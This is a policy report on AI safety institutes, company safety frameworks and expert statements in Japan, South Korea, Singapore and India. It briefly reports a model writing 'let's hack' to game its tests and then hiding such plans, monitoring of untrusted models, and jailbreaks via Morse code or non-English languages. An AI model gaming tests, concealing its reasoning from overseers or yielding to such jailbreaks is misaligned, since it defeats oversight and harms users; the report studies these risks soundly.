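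The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October 2026, 20 months after India had announced an institute. The newspaper defined such institutes as organisations designed to test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. India's network of separate projects does not fully meet that definition, which explains why the article still called for an institute. The article warned that if India waited, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the developing world. Kulkarni also called for institutions that could judge frontier models under Indian conditions.

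India is also outside the main international network of institutes. J-AISI's slides list ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not India, although the network met in New Delhi during the AI Impact Summit. An Indian institute with its own testers could contribute more to the network, particularly on languages that American companies test less thoroughly.

### Access to unreleased models

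An institute needs access to a model to test it, however well funded it is. If it finds a problem before release, the developer can fix it or delay the launch. After release, people may already have used the dangerous ability, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once users have downloaded it. Testers may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals to learn what it could do if someone defeated its safeguards.

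Kim called access to companies' models the institute's main unsolved problem. He said that companies do not invite an institute to evaluate their models just because it wants to, and that South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules, as well as better testing skills, to get access.

He said this five months after a series of agreements with the leading American developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. According to ZDNet Korea, the parties would share testing methods, use Korean-language benchmarks, red-team agents and exchange information on cyber threats. This is useful, but Kim's later complaint suggests that the agreements did not guarantee access to each new model before its release. J-AISI's agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025, similarly covers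 evaluation methods, tools and information about technical trends. The Cabinet Office hopes to build on such agreements by testing partners' new products.

South Korea's institute can most easily test the models that its own government supports. These models matter to Korean users, but they probably pose less risk of catastrophe than the leading American models because they are less likely to have dangerous new abilities.

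An institute can improve its bargaining position by offering something a developer lacks. Kim pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so a Korean test might reveal a weakness that the company missed. But each additional tester creates another opportunity for a leak and takes time before a launch, especially if the institutes test one after another.

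Kim hopes to reduce this burden by getting other countries to accept Korean results. The Japanese and Korean institutes have at least begun to compare methods, and 日本時事新聞 reports that 30 people attended their first joint technical workshop in October 2026. But accepting another country's results means trusting its testers, and there would still be no Korean-language test if the only institute with access worked in English.

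Access also depends on the US government. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* says that, after reports of White House restrictions, Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access. Britain's institute has far more staff and longer relationships with the developers than the Asian institutes do. If its access can be in doubt, they cannot assume that an agreement with a company will be enough to secure theirs.

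### The British and American institutes

The four institutes no longer share a name with their British and American counterparts, and a critic could reasonably suspect that they have nothing else in common. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

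*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, grouped Japan's institute with the British and American ones before those two changed their names. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The shared inability to stop a release was therefore part of the original model for such institutes and is not peculiar to the Asian ones.

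Japan's Cabinet Office classified the institutes by how they worked, whereas IAPS mainly considered their purposes. The Cabinet Office grouped Britain with the United States because their governments evaluate models themselves, and South Korea and Singapore with Canada because they rely on open-source tools and research communities. It wanted Japan to borrow from both groups. Its classification is more useful than IAPS's for judging whether an institute would detect a dangerous model.

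On that test Britain is far ahead. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute had about 200 staff, initial funding of £100 million and privileged access to leading models. The United States is a less clear case. The Cabinet Office put the US centre's staff at about 30, using figures from 2024, while J-AISI put it at about 60 in March 2026. The centre had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and PBS News reported that its staff were answering informally to a White House office.

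In some respects South Korea's institute now compares well with the American one. It has a legal basis, whereas in June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives was still advancing a bill to put the American centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It is also publishing more of its results, while the American centre is publishing less. But the American government has far more influence over the developers. A Senate bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

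The critic is therefore wrong about South Korea, which tests models for some of the same severe risks as Britain, though with less access. Singapore's institute does comparable research through a university but has no testing organisation like Britain's. The criticism of Japan's institute as a tester was largely fair until 2026, but the institute's new budget and planned tests for weapons-related risks could make that criticism out of date. The criticism fits India best. Researchers there are working on real safety problems, but the government has not yet built a central body that can regularly test frontier models.

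## Singapore between responsible-AI governance and frontier safety research

Singapore has contributed to research on severe risks mainly by bringing together researchers who work elsewhere. The government runs the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), whose first edition produced a list of open questions for AI researchers worldwide. The second, on 26 April 2025, was about safety. Officials from IMDA, which advises companies on responsible AI and provides voluntary testing tools such as AI Verify, helped write up the results with scientists who study loss of control.

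The meeting's timing helped because the Paris summit in February had ended without American or British signatures, and the next summit was ten months away. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting's report, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* adds that international cooperation makes better use of limited resources, a reason that suits a small country.

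### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

More than 100 people from 11 countries helped produce *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff of the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. A committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua professors, drafted it from existing lists of research priorities, and the participants commented over several rounds. Contributors gave their own views, not those of their employers.

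The Singapore Consensus sorts research problems into three groups. The first is risk assessment, which means finding out how severe and how likely a harm would be. In an "uplift study", for example, some people attempt a task with an AI's help and others attempt it without. If the first group is much better at planning a biological attack, the model is dangerous. But a test can miss an ability. Users of one system discovered only after its release that it would explain how to build a bomb if they asked in Morse code.

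The second group concerns building trustworthy systems. Developers have to specify what they want, build a system that does it, and verify that it does. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" while looking for code that would pass its tests without solving the problem. When the developer trained the model to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Nobody has a general method for writing a goal without such loopholes.

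The third group is about keeping control of a system after deployment, by monitoring it and intervening when it misbehaves. This is hard when the system is more capable than the people supervising it. One proposal is to have a weaker, trusted model monitor a stronger, untrusted one, but researchers do not yet know how often the stronger model would fool the weaker one.

### What "trustworthy" covers

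Song and colleagues equated safe AI with "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" AI. In their engineering approach, a system should meet its specification, and the specification should meet people's needs. A hiring tool that marks down women and an AI that resists shutdown both fail this standard. Researchers worried about either problem therefore have a reason to work on specification and verification, without having to agree on which harm matters more.

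The consensus was about which problems deserve research, so the participants did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Song and colleagues quoted the 2023 extinction statement, but also reported that some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible while others thought it was likely.

This shared vocabulary can obscure different assumptions about AI systems. In Singapore's guidance for companies, trustworthiness is a reason to rely on a system, whereas some control researchers assume that the system may be working against its supervisors. A bank manager who reads about a "trusted ecosystem" could easily miss that the same agenda includes ways to contain AI that should not be trusted. The contributors also left policy research out of scope, which made agreement easier because they did not have to decide whether anyone should slow AI development.

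### The 2026 edition

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's second edition came out in July 2026, after a meeting on 18 and 19 May. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included the director of South Korea's institute, staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and an official from India's IT ministry. No one from an Indian institution had contributed in 2025.

The contributors made societal resilience a fourth group of problems because prevention was failing too often. They estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders may have that long to patch software or get synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders. After that, an open model may have the same ability, and its users can remove the safeguards.

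A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Some are already in IMDA's framework, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and being able to stop it. The companion report uses the term "interruptibility" for the ability to stop an agent while it is working, which researchers also want for systems that might resist shutdown.

The 2026 edition gives stronger warnings than the 2025 edition under less dramatic headings, so comparing the headings alone would wrongly suggest that concern had fallen. In 2025, one heading referred to the "AGI and ASI control problem" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and the section on loss of control quoted the extinction statement. The 2026 heading refers to "highly capable AI systems", and the section omits the statement. Yet the 2026 contributors wrote that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within months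 or years, and that some AI systems might soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. They still judged that current systems could not cause a full loss of control.

The contributors also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This finding is awkward for Singapore, the host, because its own frameworks for AI developers are voluntary.

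### Joint tests across languages

Singapore's institute has also organised tests with the international network of institutes. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* presented a multilingual test in Paris in February 2025. The ministry was concerned that developers train and test models mainly in English, which may leave gaps in other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and speakers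 of each language judged the answers.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, within about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

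The institutes also examined whether another AI model could judge the answers, which would make such tests much cheaper. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of the English ones. Often the model being tested began with a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, the model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human judge rejected it.

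These figures come from a single run and a small number of human judges, so small differences between languages mean little. But the disagreement over Japanese is large enough to matter, because an institute that relied on the AI judge alone could be wrong about nearly one answer in five.

### Joint tests of agents

The network then tested agents, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the risks closer to its guidance for companies, with 158 tasks in nine languages. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, which is closer to catastrophic misuse.

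Some of Singapore's tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting messages from a file where one message contained a password. The testers counted refusing a harmless request as a failure, so an agent could not do well by refusing everything. They said their main aim was to improve test methods, not to rank models.

Singapore and South Korea went further with a joint test of agents published in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak data when given no malicious instructions. In one task, an assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it worked from also recorded that its own company was considering suing the other. The assistant had to remind its colleagues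 about the possible lawsuit without revealing it to the other company.

Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 ten times with each of three models, in test environments they had built separately. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by South Korea | South Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | South Korea's tasks, run by South Korea |
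|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every set of runs. The shares in the table are much lower because a run fails if the agent makes a single mistake, which is a sensible standard when one leaked password is enough to cause harm.

Model B was the best in all four columns, but its score on Singapore's tasks was 58.3% when Singapore ran them and 35.0% when South Korea did. Its handling of data was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of South Korea's, so the difference was in how often it completed the tasks correctly. Baek and colleagues therefore show why institutes should compare methods and why a government should be careful about accepting another country's score.

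### What has crossed the bridge

Singapore's supporters can reasonably call it a bridge between the United States and China, since it has ties to both. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. But it also matters whether the two sides have exchanged methods, findings or binding promises.

Methods have been the easiest thing for rivals to share. American and Chinese scientists have twice agreed on a list of research problems, and Singapore has published the multilingual test data and metrics in its open-source Moonshot toolkit. To explain why rivals might cooperate, Song and colleagues cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because every crash hurts both. The comparison works well for methods of reporting accidents but less well for methods of drawing out a model's most dangerous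 abilities, because those methods, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, may be too sensitive to share.

The joint tests have mostly connected countries that already cooperated. Neither the multilingual report nor the network's report on agents lists the United States or China among the participants. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and Britain as leaders of the multilingual exercise alongside Singapore. Australia, rather than a Chinese institute, ran the independent check in Mandarin. Chinese researchers can read the published results, but that is different from testing a model together or exchanging results that a company wants to keep private.

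This work has produced no binding commitments. Contributors to the 2026 edition called it a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and endorsing a research priority does not oblige anyone to fund it or delay a model. Singapore has since suggested two steps towards firmer arrangements, both still at the proposal stage: a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026) and an international pilot for reporting incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Song and colleagues had already listed shared incident reporting as a possible common interest, so at least one idea has moved from the scientists' agenda into a government's diplomacy.

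Singapore is therefore a bridge for research, mostly on methods. This is still useful, because governments could not enforce a promise to keep models below some level of danger without an agreed way to measure that danger.

### Convening as an economic strategy

A sceptic could say Singapore hosts these meetings because they are good for business. The government presents SCAI as supporting its national AI strategy. Song and colleagues wrote that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation", and the 2026 contributors described doubts about the safety of agents as a barrier to adopting them. Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that a Singaporean minister compared the country's hopes for AI with its rise as a financial centre, where foreign firms can operate with confidence.

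The spending also fits this reading. The S$50 million for the institute's host centre is less than Japan's institute got in a single supplementary budget, and the total does not show how much goes to severe risks. Some of Singapore's support is staff time instead, such as the four of seven members of the 2026 secretariat that IMDA provided. Hosting a meeting costs far less than building a laboratory that can test frontier models, and it may bring a small country more influence.

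But a host that only wanted to reassure investors would have had little reason to publish warnings about biological attacks and AI systems that evade oversight. The economic motive better explains what the two editions leave out, such as any call for a pause or for binding limits on developers, though the American and Chinese participants might not have agreed to such a call under any host.

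## Company commitments on frontier AI safety

No AI law in the four countries yet requires a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Two South Korean companies have promised to do this, and firms in Japan and India have made weaker promises.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government. Two of them, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics, were South Korean. More companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, maintained by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 20 signatories, none of them from Japan, Singapore or India.

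Each company promised that, before the Paris summit of February 2025, it would publish a safety framework for severe risks. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must also describe how it will keep the risk below them, for instance by changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft. If it can't keep the risk below the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

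The signatories added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A promise to act responsibly if risks become serious would not meet this standard, because nobody could show that the company had broken it.

The commitments have two large gaps. Companies choose their own thresholds, so a lax company can set them high. The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Korean models have lagged behind the best American ones, so on a literal reading the commitments may not cover any model that Naver or Samsung has built.

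### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) within a month. The framework divides the dangers into loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which is much stronger language than anything in South Korea's national ethics standards. Its main example of misuse is developing biochemical weapons.

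Naver planned to evaluate its frontier models for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. The company did not require this evaluation for less advanced models, and it would decide later what to do about future systems.

The sixfold rule is imprecise. A model that scores 20% on a test, for example, cannot improve sixfold, because the maximum is 100%. Naver suggested the amount of computing used in training as an indicator, which would make the rule measurable. But training compute would have to double about every five weeks to grow sixfold within three months, so the quarterly evaluation would usually come first unless Naver suddenly moved to a much larger model. More importantly, Naver did not say what the evaluators should test or which results would stop a release.

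For misuse, Naver used a matrix with two questions: whether the system has a general or a special purpose, and how much it needs safety guardrails. Naver (2024) explained the four results on its website:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it afterwards | Withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Release it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

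In its press release, Naver gave a system for developing biochemical materials as an example of a special-purpose system. Naver wrote that the last result could arise "in theory". An internal centre would discuss risks with the teams concerned, a working group would choose which risks to take to the board, and the board's risk management committee would make the final decision.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored Naver's framework and 11 others on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver got 10%, the second-lowest score; the median was 18% and the best was 34%. It scored 90% on how often it would evaluate models, but zero on measures to protect models from theft. They scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so Naver may do more or less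 than its score suggests.

### Naver's revision of July 2026

With its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), Naver shifted its focus from models to the services it builds with them. The framework now aims to protect users, the public and the businesses around those services from economic loss, unjust discrimination and threats to life and physical safety. If a shopping agent sent customers to a fraudulent seller, for example, Naver would classify this as economic harm to users.

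Naver uses a new matrix to decide which precautions a service needs. High-impact uses under South Korea's AI Basic Act, such as medical devices, form a "special domain". If a service in this domain could seriously affect people, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. Services with intermediate risk need suitable safety measures before launch. For a low-impact service with a narrow use, Naver takes basic precautions and deals with other problems after launch.

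Naver gave sensible reasons for this change. It now combines its own models with other companies' models, and a model that is harmless when recommending shoes may be dangerous when advising on medicines. Naver also established a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, and the board still has the final say.

But Naver wrote that it was building on the earlier framework's misuse risks and did not mention loss of control. It did not repeat the quarterly evaluations, and no cell in the new matrix bars a release. The Seoul signatories had promised to publicly explain changes in their approach. Naver explained why it was focusing on services but not why it had left out the disempowerment of humanity. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some other companies weakened their commitments without clear justification.

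Naver has moved from catastrophic risk towards responsible AI, judged by the five questions for classifying a document. It mainly adds AI to search and shopping, so it has more work to do on ordinary failures, and the AI Basic Act gives it a legal reason to organise its work around particular uses. The change does not necessarily mean that Naver is less worried about catastrophic risk.

### Samsung's framework

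Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* was closer to responsible AI from the start. It covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on phones and other consumer products. Samsung tests each model with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. A red team then plans attacks, designs tests, runs them in an isolated environment and reports the results. If the team finds a weakness, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

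Samsung's procedure is useful for finding faults in a phone assistant, but it sets no threshold for severe risk, does not address loss of control and includes no rule against release. METR therefore lists Samsung separately from the 12 companies that have published frontier safety policies.

| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Human disempowerment, biochemical weapons | Harm to life, economic loss, discrimination | Toxic, biased or false output; attacks |
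| Loss of control | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time of evaluation | Every three months, or after a sixfold improvement | Before and after launch, depending on the service | For each model, and again after fixes |
| Measurable limit on severe risk | None | None | None |
| Result that bars release | Special purpose and high need for guardrails | None stated | None stated |

Samsung wrote on its *AI Ethics* page in June 2026 that publishing the framework had helped to fulfil the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which is separate from the frontier commitments and weaker than them. Asia Business Daily reported in *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"* that Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research and Samsung signed the pledge on 22 May 2024, a day after the frontier commitments. They promised to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated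 content. Samsung's framework fits those aims much better than it fits the frontier commitments.

Samsung could argue that a model small enough to run on a phone is not frontier AI. That would be a good reason not to set catastrophic-risk thresholds for it, but it leaves open what Samsung would do if it built a much larger one.

### LG, Kakao and SK Telecom

LG AI Research has a more detailed test than either Korean signatory. Its researchers divided AI risks into 226 items, covering universal human values, social safety, issues specific to Korea and future risks. Each item has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them fails, according to Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on Strengthening AI Governance Cooperation*. LG has used the test on its own model, EXAONE, and included the list of risks in its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026).

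The all-or-nothing rule makes it fairly clear when an answer has failed, but it doesn't apply to whole models. If EXAONE failed on 30 of 10,000 prompts, LG would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and one failure about a weapon could matter more than 29 rude replies.

In December 2025, South Korea's science ministry published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on safety benchmarks. Those two models were older, however, and outscoring a competitor does not show that a model is safe enough.

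Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the South Korean government chose LG, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage as the three finalists in its national foundation model project. None of them had signed the frontier commitments, so the companies most likely to build a powerful Korean model with state support are not among those that promised to withhold one. The AI Basic Act's safety duty would still apply if the model met the Act's conditions.

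### Japanese company reports

Japanese companies have mostly described their practices instead of promising limits. Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, a company fills in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. The topics include risk management, information security, incidents, safety research and the labelling of AI content.

According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), seven Japanese companies said they would take part when the scheme began: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The OECD's list shows that all seven had filed reports by the end of June 2025, most in April. Two more Japanese companies had filed reports by March 2026.

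These reports make companies easier to compare, and a customer or journalist can check whether a company does what it describes. But a company could answer every question honestly without naming a risk it would refuse to take. For example, it could report that it tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and still release a model that failed the test. The OECD has since revised the questionnaire to broaden participation, according to its page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

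Japanese developers also help shape official policy. NTT and SB Intuitions sit on a task force of Japan's AI safety institute that is working out how companies should use the institute's testing tools. In AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), the task force warned against both unsafe AI that harms users and developers' reputations and safe AI that is so inconvenient that nobody wants it. This treats safety partly as a matter of product design, which makes sense for a chatbot that refuses too many harmless questions. It is less helpful for a model that can assist with a pathogen, because a bad decision may harm people who have never used the product.

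Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer, has a more direct role in the government's AI policy. According to Cabinet Office minutes from June 2026, its co-founder Ren Ito is a member of the AI strategy panel, as are employees of NEC and Sony.

### The New Delhi commitments

The Asia Group reports that the Indian companies Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere.

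The commitments are voluntary and have two parts. First, companies will share anonymised, aggregated data about how people use AI. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* mentions employment policy as one purpose. A government could use such data to see, for example, whether accountants use AI to check their work or to replace their assistants. Second, companies will improve how they evaluate AI in different languages and cultural settings.

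Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", but the first is mainly about economic policy. Neither involves setting a threshold for severe risk or holding back a model. This fits what Brookings (2026) described as a move at the summit from AI safety towards adoption and development.

The second commitment could still reduce severe risks. The joint tests led by Singapore found that safeguards against jailbreaking were weak in several languages. If a model refused to help make a poison in English but agreed in Telugu, testing only in English would miss the danger. The New Delhi commitments can help with this only if companies include dangerous requests in their tests, rather than just checking that translations are accurate and polite.

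### A useful model with a dangerous ability

Suppose Naver builds a general assistant that is unusually good at chemistry. Pharmacists find it helpful, but testers discover that it sometimes assists with nerve agents. The testers send it 1,000 dangerous requests and get useful help with 20. After engineers add safeguards, that number falls to two.

Under the 2024 framework, this is a general-purpose system with a high need for guardrails, so Naver must withhold it until the safeguards have proved effective. The framework does not specify whether two failures in 1,000 are few enough. If Naver wanted to sell a separate version to chemical companies, the matrix would allow access for authorised users if the need for guardrails was low and forbid release if it was high. Two managers could follow the rules and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

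A numerical threshold would help, but only if it were well chosen. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable threshold, and the improved model would meet it with a rate of 0.2%. But if each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). A good threshold would therefore also limit how often a suspicious user could try again.

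Under the 2026 framework, the public assistant would be a service in the general domain with broad use, and Naver could launch it only after taking suitable safety measures. Naver also checks whether a service meets its safety standards, and the board could refuse to approve it, but the company has not published what result would require the board to refuse. Under Samsung's procedure, the model would go back for retraining, but the procedure does not specify what happens if retraining fails.

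### Thresholds and actual releases

Naver has a measurable trigger only for when to evaluate a model, not for how much danger to accept. Vague thresholds are common at other companies too. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the 12 companies at 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. The American company xAI was more specific than most about misuse, describing an event with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it set no comparable limit for loss of control.

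Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework, which may encourage companies to make less precise promises, writing "may" where they could have written "will".

There is no public evidence that Naver's or Samsung's framework has stopped, delayed or changed a release. The best-documented case is AI Tab, a Naver service unveiled in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that Naver reviewed the service's safety at every stage from design to launch, but mentions no resulting changes. Naver may have fixed problems privately, or the service may have had no serious ones. By contrast, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders could see both the model's dangerous ability and the limits on its release.

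## Scientists in extinction-risk statements and dialogues

Few scientists from the four countries have signed open letters on extinction risk. Their signatures might be a better guide to expert opinion than government or company statements, because scientists sign only for themselves, while governments and companies choose their words with voters, customers and allies in mind. How much the low number reveals about expert opinion depends on who counts as Japanese or Indian, how each letter found its signatories, and how many signatures one should expect.

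### The 2023 extinction statement

About 690 people are listed as signatories of the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023. Eighteen of them, or 2.6%, worked in the four countries: eight in Japan, six in South Korea, three in India and one in Singapore. Germany alone had about as many, and Google DeepMind had about 60.

The Japanese names include Yoshihiko Nakamura, a roboticist and professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo; Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University; Ryota Kanai, who runs the Tokyo AI company Araya; and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. Three of the South Koreans, Jinwoo Shin, Alice Oh and Dae-Shik Kim, were professors at KAIST, a leading science university. The three from India were Hema Murthy, a retired professor from IIT Madras; Shrisha Rao of IIIT Bangalore; and Alakh Pandey, the founder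 of the education company Physics Wallah. The only one from Singapore was Harold Soh of the National University of Singapore.

These figures count signatories by place of work, because the list shows employers, not nationalities. Rafal Rzepka, who comes from Poland, is counted under Japan because he works at Hokkaido University, and Priyamvada Natarajan, who was born in India, is counted under the United States because she works at Yale. Counting by nationality would probably raise India's figure the most, since so many Indian researchers work abroad. But place of work is better for judging a country's research field and the institutions that might encourage or discourage signing.

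### How many signatures to expect

Whether 18 is a small number depends on the baseline, so the table gives each country's share of all signatories, its approximate share of the world's population, and its share of the roughly 310 signatories whom the Center listed as AI scientists. The other signatories were philosophers, politicians, executives, physicists and other public figures.

| | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of world population | AI scientists | Share of AI scientists |
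|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 7 | 2.3% |
| South Korea | 6 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5 | 1.6% |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% |
| India | 3 | 0.4% | 18% | 2 | 0.6% |

Relative to population, only India is heavily underrepresented. A country's share of authors at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, is a fairer baseline because most people do not do AI research. That share varies with the conference, the year and how authors with two employers are counted.

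Suppose, for illustration, that South Korea supplied 3% of conference authors. A proportionate share of the 310 AI scientists who signed would be about nine, and five signed. If every researcher in the world had been equally likely to sign, there would still have been about a one in ten chance of five or fewer South Koreans, so the shortfall is weak evidence of reluctance. This comparison leaves out the other signatories because conference authorship is no guide to how many American philosophers and executives will sign a letter. Including all 690 names would make the gap look much larger, with six South Koreans against an expected 21.

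With seven AI scientists, Japan would be underrepresented only if it supplied clearly more than 2.3% of authors. The numbers for India and Singapore are too small to interpret, and Singapore had only one signature.

Counting signatories can miss serious concern among a country's leading researchers, as China shows. It had about nine signatories, six of them listed as AI scientists, although Chinese researchers write far more than 2% of machine-learning papers. Yet some of China's best-known computer scientists were about to help found a series of meetings on AI catastrophe.

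### The open letters of 2025

Two campaigns in late 2025 asked for more than the 2023 statement had. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Members of the public could sign, and the institute later reported 134,015 signatures. That total is not broken down by country, and it measures the campaign's reach more than the views of scientists. Of the 19 best-known supporters the institute publicised in a newsletter, two were prominent in Chinese AI and none worked in the four countries.

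The statement still had some influence in India. Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador who runs the strategy think tank NatStrat, cited it in his foreword to NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit*. He concluded that India could legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leaders in AI.

The other campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. Its organisers check each signatory and invite only people and organisations of some standing. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names two non-profits and a research centre at Berkeley as lead organisers, none of them Asian.

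The *Individual Signatories* list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes at least three people working in South Korea, three in Singapore, two in Japan and two in India. Kurihara and Shin had also signed in 2023. Joon Ho Kwak, who had not, leads a team in the Center for Trustworthy AI at South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, which turned the national ethics standards into checks for developers. He works on responsible AI in the narrow sense and also wants international limits on the most dangerous systems. Urvashi Aneja and the Indian research group she founded, Digital Futures Lab, both signed the Global Call.

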